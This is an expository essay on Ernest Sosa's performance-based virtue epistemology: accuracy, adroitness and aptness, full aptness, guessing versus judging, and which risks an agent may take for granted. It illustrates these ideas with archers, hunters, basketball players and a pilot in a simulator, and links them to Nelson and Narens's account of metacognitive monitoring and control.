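# How Agents Judge the Risk of Their Own Failure: Self-Monitoring as a Second-Order Competence in Humans and AI

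## Competence, success and aptness

Self-monitoring is the ability of an agent to judge how likely its own attempts are to succeed, and to use that judgement to decide whether to go ahead, hold back or seek help. It is distinct from skill at the task. An excellent surgeon may still accept cases that are beyond her, and a mediocre weather forecaster may know quite well which days he cannot predict. Philosophers study self-monitoring within the theory of knowledge, and psychologists study it as part of metacognition, which is roughly what people know about their own thinking and how they use that knowledge. Computer scientists ask whether an AI system can recognise the questions it will get wrong.

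Much of the philosophical vocabulary comes from Ernest Sosa, a philosopher at Rutgers University and a pioneer of virtue epistemology. Virtue epistemologists hold that a belief has good standing because a good ability produced it. According to the survey *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, Sosa first sketched this idea in 1980 and introduced his general scheme for assessing performances in 2007.

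### Three questions about one shot

A performance is an attempt with an aim. Sosa (2009), in *Knowing full well*, explains how to assess a performance using the example of an archer shooting at a target. He calls a shot accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it hits because it is skilful.

The three questions assess an attempt relative to its own aim, not whether it was worth making. Sosa imagines a man who draws a large circle in the sand at his feet and fires into it. His shot is accurate but has no value to anybody. A murderer's shot can also be excellent as a shot. Conversely, someone who aims at an attacker's head and hits the shoulder has shot badly, but may still stop the attack.

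The third question is needed because a skilful shot can hit the target without hitting it through skill. In Sosa's case of the two gusts, an archer releases an arrow well, but a gust of wind pushes it so far off course that it would miss the target altogether. A second gust then pushes it back, and it lands in the bull's-eye. The shot was accurate. It was also skilful, because the arrow left the bow at an angle, direction and speed that would have taken it to the bull's-eye in normal conditions. But it hit because the second gust happened to blow it back, not because of the archer's skill.

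A shot needs more than skill among the causes of the hit to be apt. The good release was among the causes here too, since a wilder arrow would presumably have ended up somewhere else, with or without the gusts. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling, in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, quote Sosa's remark from *Judgment and Agency* (2015) that success may derive from competence "deviantly, by luck". He therefore requires that the success manifest the competence, roughly as a glass that shatters when dropped manifests its fragility. That relation is hard to define in general, but we can judge the case of the two gusts without a general definition.

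Aptness also comes in degrees. A weekend tennis player may hit one serve that is far better than usual and indistinguishable from a champion's ace. The champion's serve is more apt because it manifests a reliable ability, while the weekend player's manifests little ability or none.

An inapt performance is one that fails or succeeds only by luck. The risk of inaptness is the chance of either outcome, and it can be much higher than the chance of failing. An archer who shoots in a swirling wind and considers only her chance of missing will underestimate her risk of inaptness, because some of the hits she can expect will be due to the wind.

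### What a competence consists of

A competence is a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries. Like other dispositions, it can exist without being exercised, so an archer keeps hers on days when she doesn't shoot. Buhr and colleagues express it as a conditional with a probability attached: if this archer tries to hit the bull's-eye, she has, say, an even chance of hitting it. How high the probability must be depends on the activity. Carter points out in *De Minimis Normativism* that a basketball player who sinks slightly under half of his free throws lacks the skill, while a baseball batter who connects at the same rate is more than skilled enough.

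The conditional needs a further clause, because nobody succeeds reliably in every state and every place. Sosa therefore divides a competence into three parts: skill, shape and situation. His example is a driver, in a passage that Carter quotes from a book of 2017:

- Skill is what the driver has in her brain, nervous system and body as a result of learning to drive. She keeps it while she is asleep, and she keeps it while she is drunk.
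- Shape is her present condition. To drive well now, she must also be awake, sober and alert.
- Situation covers what lies outside her, such as the surface of the road and the light.

When all three are in place, the driver has what Sosa calls the complete competence to drive well on that road. On sheet ice she loses the complete competence but keeps all of her skill, so sliding there would not reflect badly on her as a driver.

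A drunk archer evidently keeps some part of her ability, though she cannot use it while drunk. Buhr and colleagues point out that she only has to sober up to get the ability back, whereas a person who never had the skill needs years of training. They use this comparison to answer the objection that she has lost her skill for the evening and that shape is an unnecessary addition.

Convention partly determines which conditions count as suitable. Golfers do not expect anyone to play through a flood, while salmon fishers have different expectations. Golf's formal rules also settle some of these questions. On Sosa's view, the conditions that matter are those under which people value good performance in the activity. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* applies the same idea to eyesight, whose reliability we judge by how well someone sees when sober, alert and in good light.

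Aptness depends on the complete competence. If the archer is too drunk to shoot reliably and the arrow goes in anyway, the hit is inapt, however many tournaments she has won. She needs to monitor her condition and situation because they can change while her skill stays much the same. Over an afternoon she may tire, get cold hands or feel the wine she had with lunch, and her situation can change even faster, between one arrow and the next. A long record of past shots is good evidence about her skill, but it cannot settle whether the next shot is within her powers, because that also depends on her current condition and situation, which the record averages over. She has to look at the wind and notice the state of her own arms. She need not check everything that could go wrong, since Sosa allows an agent to rely on some default assumptions without negligence. She may also need to assess her skill,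 for instance when she faces a distance that she has never tried.

### Belief as a performance

Sosa discusses archery because he thinks belief works in the same way. Philosophers often describe belief as aiming at truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* explains this to mean that a commitment to truth is part of what makes an attitude a belief rather than, for example, a desire or an act of imagination. The idea is meant to explain why people cannot believe things at will, and why it is odd to assert "I believe that it is raining, but it is not raining".

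The aim need not be conscious. In an interview with Marshall in *The Virtue Epistemologist*, Sosa distinguishes perception, which has the function of representing our surroundings accurately whether or not we intend anything, from judgment, in which we deliberately try to answer a question correctly. He also distinguishes judging from guessing. A quiz contestant who guesses wants the correct answer because it wins the prize, but she does not take herself to be answering from knowledge. Someone who judges is trying to get the answer right through competence.

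If belief is a performance, it can be assessed in the same three ways. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if the believer formed it competently, and apt if it is true because she formed it competently. Sosa argues that knowledge is apt belief. He calls this basic kind "animal knowledge" and also recognises more demanding kinds.

The thesis neatly accounts for a problem epistemologists have worked on since Edmund Gettier raised it in 1963. Suppose a woman has excellent reason to think her colleague is in Paris, and concludes that he is in France. He is actually in Lyon. Her conclusion is true and she reasoned well, but few people would say she knows he is in France. As with the two gusts, one mishap takes her away from the truth and another brings her back, and her competence does not explain why she is right.

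Sosa also applies the account to the question in Plato's *Meno* of why we prize knowledge above true opinion, when a true opinion about the way to Larissa would get a traveller there just as well. He answers that success through competence is generally a better performance than success through luck, and that knowledge is one instance of success through competence.

Some philosophers deny that all apt belief is knowledge, or that all knowledge is apt belief. Chrisman (2012), in *The Normative Evaluation of Belief and the Aspectual Classification of Belief and Knowledge Attributions*, notes two objections. Jennifer Lackey argues that when we learn something from another person, we are right more because of the informant's skill than our own. Duncan Pritchard gives the case of a traveller who looks at the one real barn in a district full of convincing façades. He uses his eyes competently and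 is right, yet many philosophers deny that he knows. Sosa, in his later work, holds that the traveller does know.

Chrisman's own, more fundamental objection is that belief is a state, and a state is not a performance. Ordinary grammar supports him. Ho illustrates the grammatical tests in *Epistemic Normativity as Performance Normativity*: "Archie was shooting the arrow" is normal English, but "Stephen Hawking was believing that black holes exist" is not. Sosa had pointed to living statues at tourist sites, whose stillness is a sustained performance. Ho replies with the example of a performer who dresses as the Statue of Liberty and falls asleep in costume. He is still in the state of looking like the statue, but he is no longer performing, because the performance was keeping himself in that state.

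Ho then offers a repair. When people call a painting skilful, they admire the painter's work, which they judge through its result. Similarly, to call a belief competent is to assess the thinking that produced or maintained it. In a later paper, Chrisman doubts that this sort of approach can be complete, since much more than a belief's origin can bear on its standing. That may be right about belief in general, but Ho's version is enough for self-monitoring. A person who wonders whether she can answer a question is assessing an attempt to answer it, and that attempt is a performance even if the resulting belief is a state.

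### Judging the attempt

An archer's skill with the bow is a first-order competence, and her ability to judge whether a shot would be apt, given her skill, her condition and the situation, is a second-order one. Carter stresses that such assessments are themselves performances, so an agent may be good or bad at them whatever her level at the task. For example, a poor archer may know her limits precisely, while a skilled one may be unable to tell when she is too tired to shoot. The ability matters little in a competition, where the archer must shoot when her turn comes, but a hunter can let the animal go. Sosa reserves his highest grade, full aptness, for shots guided by an apt assessment of the risk.

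The psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into an object-level, where learning or remembering happens, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. In monitoring, information flows up and updates the model, while in control it flows down and starts, continues or stops an activity at the object-level. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. The speaker learns nothing about the other end by speaking, so control needs monitoring as a separate component. Monitoring can also exist without control, and they compare such a system to a spy who gathers information but cannot act on it.

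The archer is monitoring when she notices that her arms are trembling, and she exercises control if she then lowers the bow. Monitoring and control can each fail without the other failing. Sosa draws the same distinction in older language, between failing to perceive a risk that one should have perceived and perceiving it but responding with foolhardiness or cowardice.

A failure of monitoring and a failure of control can produce the same test score. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which college students studied a list at their own pace, with instructions to stay on each item until they were sure they would recall it. On the test they recalled 49%. The students may have misjudged what they had learned. Nelson and Narens suggest that this could happen when a person tests herself on an item that is still in short-term memory and takes her easy recall as a sign that she will remember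 it later. But the students may also have stopped before they were sure, and Nelson and Narens call for more research on the role of motivation. To tell the two failures apart, an experimenter needs separate measures of monitoring and control. Nelson and Narens typically use the learner's own reports for monitoring and an outcome such as study time for control. They treat the reports as imperfect measurements of the learner's mind, and consider the distortions worth studying because she will act on her judgments anyway.

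## Judging whether one's own performance would be apt

A hunter, unlike an archer in a competition, has to choose her shots. In the 2009 paper *Knowing full well*, Sosa judges each shot by a hunter named Diana both for marksmanship and for her choice to take it. To choose well, she must pick a target that is worth hitting and that she has a reasonable chance of hitting.

Suppose Diana, a hunter, sees a deer at the far edge of a clearing. If she shoots and hits it through skill, her shot is apt, even if she should never have tried it at that distance. Sosa treats deliberately holding back as a performance too, with the aim of avoiding failure. A hunter who doesn't shoot cannot miss, so even one who lets an easy and valuable target go has competently avoided failure, and her holding back is apt. Sosa accepts this awkward result but calls the holding back apt only in a narrow sense, and he adds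 a second standard for the choice itself. A shot is meta-apt if the hunter took a suitable risk through her competence at choosing shots. He needed this standard mainly to explain how suspending judgment can be right or wrong when it is not an attempt at the truth.

### From meta-aptness to full aptness

Sylvan's *Can Performance Epistemology Explain Higher Epistemic Value?* traces how Sosa has repeatedly revised the link between the two standards. In 2007 Sosa described the better kind of knowledge as "apt belief aptly noted", meaning that a person aptly believes something and also aptly believes that this belief is apt. In his 2011 book *Knowing Full Well*, he found this too weak, because someone can perform aptly and assess the risk well even when the assessment has nothing to do with the performance. He therefore called a performance fully apt only if it is apt because it is meta-apt,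 where "because" means that the assessment must help to guide the performance.

*Judgment and Agency* (2015) contains the definitions that most later discussion uses:

- A shot is reflectively competent if it accords with the archer's competent second-order awareness that it would be apt.
- It is reflectively apt if the shot is apt and her awareness that it would be apt is apt too.
- It is fully apt if, in a sentence that Buhr and colleagues quote, it is "guided to aptness through the agent's reflectively apt risk assessment".

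As a reviewer of *Judgment and Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, reflective aptness consists of two separate conditions, and full aptness connects them.

"Awareness" has an unusual meaning in the first definition, because a competent assessment can be wrong. Aptness includes accuracy, so if Diana aptly assesses that her shot would be apt, it would be.

That seems to ask for more than an archer can know before she shoots. If she hits nine times out of ten, she cannot tell in advance which arrow will miss. But Sosa sometimes adds a qualification, which Sylvan quotes, that the agent is aware that the performance would be apt "(likely enough)". On this reading, the archer needs to know only that her chance is good enough, and she can be right about that even when she misses. The weaker reading seems preferable because somebody could meet its standard. We also judge weather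 forecasters this way, and do not call them incompetent for one dry day after they forecast a 90% chance of rain.

According to Sosa, the chance of scoring that a basketball player needs to justify a shot depends on where she and her teammates are standing, how much time is left and whether the shot is worth three points.

Sosa keeps this structure in *Epistemic Explanations* (2021) under the name "telic normativity" (the assessment of attempts by their aims) and says more about the background conditions an agent may take for granted. In *Stratified Virtue Epistemology* (2023), Carter accepts the division into levels but revises the account of fully apt judgment, including how the levels connect.

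All versions face a threat of regress. Diana's assessment is itself a performance that could be fully apt or fall short, so a sceptic may ask whether she must also assess her assessment. Sosa replies that each further level adds less than the one before, that humans soon reach the limit of their ability, and that nobody is at fault for failing to exceed human limits. In a 2017 book, he adds that the agent normally needs only animal knowledge that she would perform aptly, and animal knowledge requires no further assessment.

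Buhr and colleagues think this leaves the top level of assessment without support. They would add the ability to check whether one's beliefs fit together, which gives a person some confidence without a higher-level assessment. Such a check is useful, but it cannot replace a track record, because an archer's beliefs about her own skill may fit together perfectly even if they are all too flattering.

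### Four cases

*Judgment and Agency* describes Diana, a hunter who has drunk a lot of wine and sees a rabbit run past in foggy twilight. She thinks she has little chance of hitting it, but she shoots anyway and hits it through skill, because the wine and the fog have affected her less than she supposes. Her shot is apt but not reflectively competent. She underrates herself and then ignores her own estimate, and the two mistakes cancel out. If she had acted on the estimate, she would have passed up a shot she was able to make.

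The 2009 paper describes a similar hunter who has been drinking and shoots in stormy weather. He reasonably thinks the risk is too high, but he turns out to be just sober enough and the wind happens to drop. His shot, too, is apt but not well chosen. Unlike Diana, he assessed the evidence sensibly and went wrong only in shooting anyway. In Nelson and Narens's terms, his monitoring was sound but his control failed.

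In the reverse case, a hunter assesses the risk competently, takes a shot well worth taking, and misses. Her choice was good even though the shot was inapt. Anyone who judges the choice by its result will wrongly think it was bad, and she will make the same mistake if she concludes from one miss that she should have held back.

The third case is a basketball player who does not know where her range ends. She shoots indiscriminately from distances around the limit, and this time she happens to be standing just inside it. From that spot she is reliable enough, and the ball goes in through her skill, so the shot is apt. But she would have shot just as readily from a step further back, where she is not reliable enough. Sosa describes this as a difference in safety: from where she stood she would not easily have missed, but she could easily have been standing somewhere else. (Whether a danger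 that no player would watch for, such as a spectator about to throw a tomato, also spoils a shot is a separate question.)

A teammate could have the same skill but also know where her range ends. If both players shoot from the same spot, the two shots may look the same on a recording. The difference appears only over a series of chances at various distances, when the teammate passes if she is just beyond her range and the first player keeps shooting.

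In the last case, Diana aptly assesses that her shot would be apt, but then tosses a coin to decide whether to take it. The coin comes up heads, and she shoots and hits. The shot is reflectively apt but not fully apt, because the assessment did not guide it. A rough test for guidance is to ask what she would have done if her assessment had been unfavourable. She would still have tossed the coin and shot on heads.

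| Case | Is the shot apt? | Does the agent competently assess that it would be? | Does the assessment guide the shot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana underrates herself in the fog and hits | Yes | No | No |
| A hunter chooses well and misses | No | Yes | Yes |
| A player shoots from barely inside a range she does not know | Yes | No | No |
| Diana assesses the shot correctly, then tosses a coin | Yes | Yes | No |
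| A player who knows her range shoots from inside it and scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last shot is fully apt.

### Guessing and judging

Sosa applies the scheme to belief by distinguishing guessing from judging. A quiz contestant who guesses wants only to be right, but an oncologist who tells a patient that a growth is benign should aim for more, because the patient will rely on her word. Sosa therefore defines judging as affirming something with the aim of being right aptly.

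This definition makes monitoring part of judging well. The oncologist's judgment aims at apt affirmation, and to reach that aim through competence rather than luck, she must be able to tell when her affirmation would be apt. Suppose she reads an unusual scan correctly through skill, but has no idea whether she can read scans of this kind reliably. Her affirmation is apt, but on Sosa's account her judgment is not. She is like the basketball player who does not know her range. The contestant, by contrast, may say the first thing that comes to mind if a wrong answer carries no penalty.

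Sosa does not require this of perception and other "functional" beliefs, which can be apt without any assessment of risk.

Sosa's most discussed example of a guess comes from an eye test. The letters shrink line by line until he is no longer sure whether he sees an E or an F, but he keeps answering because the test requires it. Unknown to him, he gets that line right every year. He is guessing, since he does not think his eyesight is reliable enough at that size. But his answers manifest a reliable ability, so Sosa counts them as apt and credits himself with a low form of animal knowledge.

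In Sosa's eye-exam example, the man needs confirmation that he stays reliable as the letters shrink, not just more confidence. Therapy could make him feel surer of the small letters without changing anything else, and Sosa thinks this might leave him worse off. So a person's confidence may match her success rate exactly and still fall short of what Sosa asks if the match is a coincidence, because the confidence has to come from a competence at assessing herself.

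In *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing*, Carter denies that the patient at the eye test knows what the letters are. Sosa treats this patient, the basketball player and Diana in the fog as alike, since all three perform aptly without a competent assessment. Carter distinguishes the oblivious basketball player, who has no opinion about whether she is within range, from Diana, whose opinion is wrong. Diana's belief counts against her own shot, and Carter calls such a belief a performative defeater.

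A belief can count against a performance by suggesting either that the attempt will fail or that any success would be due to luck. To illustrate the first, Carter imagines telling Diana that a prankster has put invisible force fields around many distant targets. She now has reason to expect a miss, but if she hits a target, she will still deserve the credit. His example of the second is the singer Adele, who has reported dread before going on stage. She does not doubt that she knows the notes, only that her performance will show it.

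Carter argues that the patient resembles Diana. He starts from William James's observation that wanting the truth involves two competing aims, gaining truths and avoiding errors. Someone who is sure gives great weight to avoiding error, while someone who guesses accepts a high risk of error for a chance at the truth. A person who knows she is guessing therefore sees herself as accepting more risk than knowledge allows, and Carter takes this awareness to be a defeater.

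He supports the argument with chicken sexers, who in the standard philosophical example sort chicks by sex reliably but cannot explain how. He says that a sexer who believes her answers has animal knowledge, but an equally accurate one who thinks she is guessing does not. If an optician told the patient how accurate his guesses were, the patient could stop guessing and begin to know.

The weakest step in the argument is from "I am guessing" to "I am probably not reliable enough here". Sosa says only that the patient does not recognise his competence as reliable enough. The patient may simply have no opinion about it, as the basketball player has none about her range. He can follow the instruction "just guess" without forming a view of how often he will be right.

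Carter's distinction between the oblivious and the mistaken is useful however we define knowledge, because the two go wrong in different ways. A player who has no idea of her range will take too many shots from too far out. A hunter who underestimates her ability and, unlike Diana, acts on that estimate will stay home on evenings when she would have done well. Her mistake may also be harder to correct, because she never takes the shots that would reveal it.

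Carter also describes a case of very slight doubt. Elodin, a gambler, has bet that he can recite more digits of pi than his friends, and one error will lose him the bet. He has recited as many as 60 digits in practice, but has concluded that he is reliable enough only up to the 40th. A friend tells him the right figure is 39. Elodin thinks the friend is wrong but cannot rule it out, and he recites the 40th digit correctly. Carter counts this as a kind of guess, because Elodin believes he is reliable enough but does not think he knows it. The friend's remark makes Elodin doubt only where the threshold lies, and does not change his memory of the digit.

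### When the assessment takes place, and what it is about

Sosa writes in a footnote that the second-order awareness "need be neither conscious nor temporally prior" to the act. Buhr and colleagues think this conflicts with his requirement that the awareness guide the act. A player who takes a risky shot without thinking, and works out the next day that it was her best option, has not improved yesterday's shot. Similarly, someone who sees a barn and later recalls that the light was good has performed a new act of thinking, which cannot have guided the original judgment. An assessment made at the same moment as the act might guide it, but they say this would need an explanation, perhaps from psychology. They conclude that in many interesting cases the assessment must come first.

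They are right about later assessments. But in his footnote Sosa says only that the awareness need not come earlier, and he may have had simultaneous awareness in mind. Such awareness is easy to understand when a performance takes time. If an archer feels her arm begin to shake while she is aiming, she can still lower the bow, so her assessment guides the rest of the performance while it is under way.

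An agent's awareness of whether a performance would be apt can also be subconscious. In *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, Sosa distinguishes a first degree of reflection, in which the mind turns back on itself consciously or subconsciously, from a second degree, which must be conscious. Allowing for subconscious reflection answers the worry that a player has no time to deliberate before each shot, but it does not settle what form the subconscious assessment takes. The epistemologists David Henderson and Terence Horgan argue that sensitivity to risk need not involve a belief about one's own performance.

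A person has less opportunity to guide a quick judgment while making it. But the belief she forms usually outlasts the judgment, and she can later keep it or give it up. The person who recalls the good light cannot improve her original judgment, but her later assessment can guide her in keeping the belief.

Buhr and colleagues raise a second problem, about what the agent should be assessing. Sosa imagines a swimmer lost in the open sea who must pick one of 360 directions with no reason to prefer any of them. He swims straight ahead and reaches land. Sosa calls this minimally apt, since the man at least did not swim in circles. Buhr and colleagues object that he found the right direction by sheer luck, and that aptness was supposed to exclude luck. They would instead judge the parts of the performance separately. The swimming and the decision to try for land were apt, but the choice of direction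 was not, and neither was the combined act of finding the shore and swimming to it.

Whether a performance is apt thus depends on how it is described, and they take the relevant description from the agent's intention. They use Sosa's case of Simone, a pilot who trains in a flight simulator and cannot tell whether she is in it or in a real plane. If she intends to hit whatever targets appear, she may do so aptly in either place, but if she intends to hit real enemy targets, her success also depends on where she is.

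The same point applies to self-monitoring, although Buhr and colleagues do not develop it in that direction. The swimmer can be right that he can swim several miles and still have no reason to expect to reach land. An oncologist may know that she identifies tumours on scans very reliably, but be much less reliable at finding out why a patient is losing weight. The question "Would I succeed?" has no definite answer until the agent settles what counts as success, and she can be well calibrated under one description of her task and badly calibrated under another.

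### Whether good judgment makes the shot better

It is hard to deny that people do well to assess their risks, but Sosa makes the stronger claim that full aptness is "the fully desirable status for performances in general". He wants this to explain why a careful judgment is better than a clairvoyant's hunch. The clairvoyant, a standard figure in epistemology, has a reliable power to sense distant facts but no reason to think that he has it. Sosa grants him animal knowledge, but says that it falls short in the way that any performance does without a good assessment behind it.

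Sylvan replies that this explanation needs a general principle. An apt performance would have to be better, as a performance of its kind, when an apt awareness that one can perform aptly guides it, and worse when none does. Sylvan then argues against relying on that principle with a dilemma:

1. If only deeds and attempts count as performances, the principle is false.
2. If intentions and policies count as well, the principle cannot explain why careful judgment is better simply as an instance of how we assess performances.
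3. Performances include either only deeds and attempts, or intentions and policies as well.
4. So the principle is either false or unable to give the explanation that Sosa wants.

Sylvan supports the first premise with a counterexample. Dave was a professional skateboarder in his teens and has not stood on a board for fifteen years. Old friends offer him $50 if he can still do a certain trick as well as he used to, but if he fails, he must buy them all a dinner he cannot afford. He has no good reason to think he can still do it, but he accepts out of brazen confidence and performs the trick perfectly. His decision was foolish, but a well-founded belief in his ability would not have made the trick any better.

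Sosa answers that we can consider a performance as a deed or as an aiming, and that the quality of the guiding belief does affect how good the aiming is. He also points to tennis, where a good player weighs the risk and reward of each stroke, and we criticise her for a badly chosen shot even if she executes it well. Sylvan thinks Dave's attempt was as excellent as the trick. He finds the tennis example unsuitable because a player who picks too hard a shot also lacks the first-order reliability to make it. A proper test needs a player whose skill is intact but whose evidence about it is misleading. If such a player ignores good reason to think she has lost her touch and plays as well as ever, Sylvan sees nothing wrong with her strokes.

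The second premise concerns Sosa's further reply that a stored belief is more like a policy. A driver may have a policy of signalling before every turn, which each signal carries out. Similarly, a lasting belief may be a policy of affirming something when the question comes up. Sylvan agrees that a policy is worse if it ignores apparent risks, but denies that this makes it less skilful. We hardly speak of skilful policies, and when we call a plan skilful we seem to mean that carrying it out perfectly would be skilful. A defender of Sosa who appeals to other ways a policy can be good or bad is no longer explaining the value of knowledge by analogy with archery. A Kantian, who thinks policies must answer to reason and not to a target, could say the same things. Sylvan considers the third premise uncontroversial.

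The skateboarder refutes the principle as a claim about all performances, but Sosa's own contrast between the competitor and the hunter suggests a narrower version that survives. Dave's friends were betting on the trick, which did not include his choice to attempt it. But choosing the shot is part of hunting, and deciding which operations to perform is part of a surgeon's job. A surgeon who takes on an operation with no idea whether she can manage it, and performs it perfectly, has operated as well as anyone could but has still done her job badly. Whether self-assessment improves a performance therefore depends on whether the activity includes the choice to attempt it. Sosa can argue that inquiry includes this choice, since an inquirer can usually leave a question open, but he would then need facts about inquiry and not only a general truth about performances.

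Sylvan's last objection applies even if the principle is true. Full aptness requires an agent to respond to her actual chances of failing, which can differ from the chances her evidence suggests. Suppose a surgeon has a dependable sense of which operations she can manage, and a colleague she has good reason to trust mistakenly warns her that her hands have become unsteady. The surgeon ignores the warning, relies on her own sense and operates successfully. She may meet every condition in Sosa's definition, since her skill, her assessment and the link between them are all sound. But she was also negligent, because she had no reason to dismiss the warning.

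## Which risks an agent must watch for and which it may ignore

The surgeon was negligent because she ignored her colleague's warning, but most dangers come without one. During the operation the power could fail, an earthquake could strike or she could have a stroke, and any of these would ruin her work. She cannot check for every such danger, because checking takes time and attention that she needs for the patient. A theory of self-monitoring therefore has to explain which risks she must assess and which she may ignore.

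*Judgment and Agency* defines full aptness as requiring an apt assessment of risk, but it does not say which risks the agent must assess. Some of Sosa's critics have argued that, as it stands, the definition asks too much.

### The tomato that missed

The critics imagine two equally skilled basketball players who shoot from the same spot. Both know their range, judge that the shot would be apt, and score. But while the second player is shooting, an angry fan throws a tomato that would have made him miss. A man in the row in front happens to stand up and is hit instead, and the player never finds out.

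The argument runs as follows:

1. A shot is fully apt only if the player is aptly aware that it would be apt.
2. Apt awareness is accurate, so the shot would indeed be apt.
3. A shot that would be apt is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been inapt.
4. The second player's shot was not safe, because the tomato could easily have hit him.
5. So his shot was not fully apt.
6. If full aptness is the fully desirable status for a performance, his shot fell short in a way that the first player's did not.
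7. But his shot was just as good.

The last two statements conflict, so Sosa has to give something up. The critics defend the last one by asking how a coach would react. A coach can fault a player who doesn't know his range, but not one who fails to spot tomato throwers. He would rightly criticise a player who turned round before every shot to look for them. If the coach gave the two players a joint prize for the best shot of the game, the first player would look ridiculous complaining about sharing it because of a tomato that never arrived.

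The third step is less convincing. The player took the shot and it was apt, so it seems true that the shot "would be apt", even if the tomato could easily have reached him. But the critics have other evidence that Sosa required safety in 2015. He faulted the player who does not know her range because she "might too easily have shot inaptly", and he explained the barn-façade case similarly. Carter notes that Sosa sometimes writes "assessment" instead of "awareness", and thinks the weaker word may avoid the problem.

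Sosa's qualification "(likely enough)" does not settle which risks an agent may ignore, because it leaves open whether a tomato already in the air counts against the player's chance of success.

### When a check is worth its cost

Sosa already allows an agent to take some risk, as long as it is not too high. But the amount of risk cannot explain the difference between a player who does not know his range and the player whom the tomato nearly hit. Both could be equally likely to miss, yet only the first would have shot badly. The critics therefore distinguish types of risk as well as amounts. On their revised definition, a performance is fully apt if the agent is aptly aware that no non-negligible risk endangers it, and this awareness guides the performance to aptness.

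To explain which types are negligible, they describe a simple model of a performer. Other things being equal, she does better if more of her attempts succeed, and she also does better if she makes more attempts. The critics call these reliability and productivity. Neither always takes priority: a tiny gain in reliability may not justify a large loss of productivity, and the reverse is also true. A type of risk is worth monitoring if and only if it meets two conditions:

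- Monitoring it improves the performer's balance of reliability and productivity.
- The improvement is worth at least as much as the cost of acquiring the means to monitor and using them.

A basketball player must watch for the risk of shooting from too far out, but she may ignore the risk that someone will throw a tomato at her. She could shoot from too far out at any point in the game, and she can learn her range fairly easily by keeping track of her hits and misses. When she is too far out, she can usually pass or dribble instead. Tomato throwers are very rare, and looking for them takes time she could spend shooting.

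To illustrate the first condition with invented numbers, suppose a player takes fifteen shots a game and scores with half of them. If looking over her shoulder means she takes one fewer shot a game, she loses half a basket on average. Even if looking protects her from every tomato, she scores more by looking only if fans would otherwise spoil more than one shot in fifteen. This calculation counts only baskets, whereas the critics leave open how to weigh reliability against productivity.

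The second condition covers checks that a player can make without losing any shots. The critics imagine a player who would avoid one tomato in a long career by looking round in this way. They think her coach should still tell her to stop, and that anyone watching would call her paranoid.

The calculation also depends on where she plays. In an arena where fans throw tomatoes during one shot in five, she should look around. So to apply the test, we have to decide which range of circumstances to average over.

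### Barn façades

That decision matters for the traveller who looks at the one real barn in a district full of façades. In 2015 Sosa held that the traveller's belief that it is a barn is apt but not fully apt, because he could easily have been looking at a façade. This would explain why many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, if they mean knowledge that requires full aptness.

Under the revised definition, that explanation no longer works. Façades are very rare, and walking round every barn would take a long time. Someone who did so would seem as paranoid as the player who keeps looking for tomatoes. The risk is negligible, so the traveller's belief is fully apt and he knows that he is looking at a barn.

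Sosa thus faces a dilemma. If full aptness requires safety, he can explain why the traveller lacks knowledge, but he has to find fault with a good basketball shot. If it does not, he need not fault the shot, but he can no longer explain what is wrong with the traveller's belief.

He might reply that façades are a serious risk in this particular district. The critics answer that a tomato would then be a serious risk for a player under attack. The cases differ because one tomato threatens one shot, while a district full of façades could mislead the traveller many times. A closer match would be an arena where fans throw something at most shots. But the traveller does not know what sort of district he is in, so to protect himself there he would have to check barns everywhere he went, which is not worth the trouble. Local frequencies are a fair standard only for someone who has reason to know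 them, so the critics' answer still holds despite the difference between the cases.

They advise Sosa to accept the weaker definition and find another explanation of what the traveller lacks. They suggest that the success involved in apt belief, or at least in apt perceptual belief, may have to be more than truth.

### What a fielder may take for granted

Sosa developed his own answer in his 2017 book and in *Epistemic Explanations*. An athlete must consider how tired he is and how far he is from the target, but he need not consider whether an earthquake, a flash tornado or a hydrogen bomb might strike. Sosa's main example is a baseball fielder who makes a fine catch in a night game under lights that could have failed at any moment. That risk does not make the catch any worse.

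Sosa calls steady lighting a background condition, one that must hold for the agent's skill, shape or situation to be in place. Carter's example is a figure skater. She needs to be alert, which requires a working thalamus (a structure deep in the brain), and she needs flat ice, which requires that no sinkhole open beneath the rink. If a background condition fails, the performance suffers. The fielder, for example, will probably drop the ball if the lights go out. But as long as the condition holds, the agent can perform fully aptly without knowing that it holds, and even if it could easily have failed.

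The fielder may therefore assume that the lights will stay on until he has reason to doubt it, such as a flicker or an announcement over the loudspeakers. Without such a reason, Sosa thinks it would be negligent for him to take his attention off the ball and worry about the lights. It would also be negligent for him to ignore his own exhaustion, because his condition is something he should be watching.

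A negligent agent misses a risk that she should have noticed, while a reckless one, like the hunter in the storm, sees the risk and goes ahead anyway. Greco, reviewing *Epistemic Explanations*, reports that Sosa uses both faults to object to evidentialism, roughly the view that a person's evidence determines what she is justified in believing. For example, a detective's evidence may point to the butler only because she never interviewed the other guests. If she concludes that he did it, her belief fits her evidence, but she should have suspended judgment.

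The fielder can also rely on other people to watch the lights. Williams (2025), in *Skepticism and Virtue Epistemology*, points out that nobody would play baseball at night if stadium lights were not generally reliable, and that officials could investigate if there were cause for concern. An electrician who gave no thought to the lights would be negligent, although the fielder is not. So the risks a person may ignore depend partly on whose job it is to watch for them.

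### The pilot and the simulator

Sosa tests the idea further with Simone, the pilot who cannot tell a flight simulator from a real plane. In the 2021 version, she is an experienced fighter pilot whose superiors now test her in a simulator without telling her. She is usually in the simulator, but today she is really flying, and she correctly believes she is.

Gómez-Alonso (2021), in *Sosa, general assumptions, and the skeptical trojan horse*, notes that Sosa has changed his verdict on Simone. In 2015 Sosa thought she had animal knowledge of her surroundings but seemed to fall short of full knowledge. He now says she knows full well what is going on around her, since she may assume by default that she is in a real plane. But she lacks a higher grade of knowledge, which he calls secure knowledge. A person has secure knowledge if she knows something full well and could not easily have lost the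 relevant competence while continuing to make judgments on the question.

A fielder stops playing if the lights fail, because he can see that something has gone wrong. Simone would make judgments just as confidently in the simulator as in the air. Her default assumption is more dangerous than his, because nothing would alert her if it were false.

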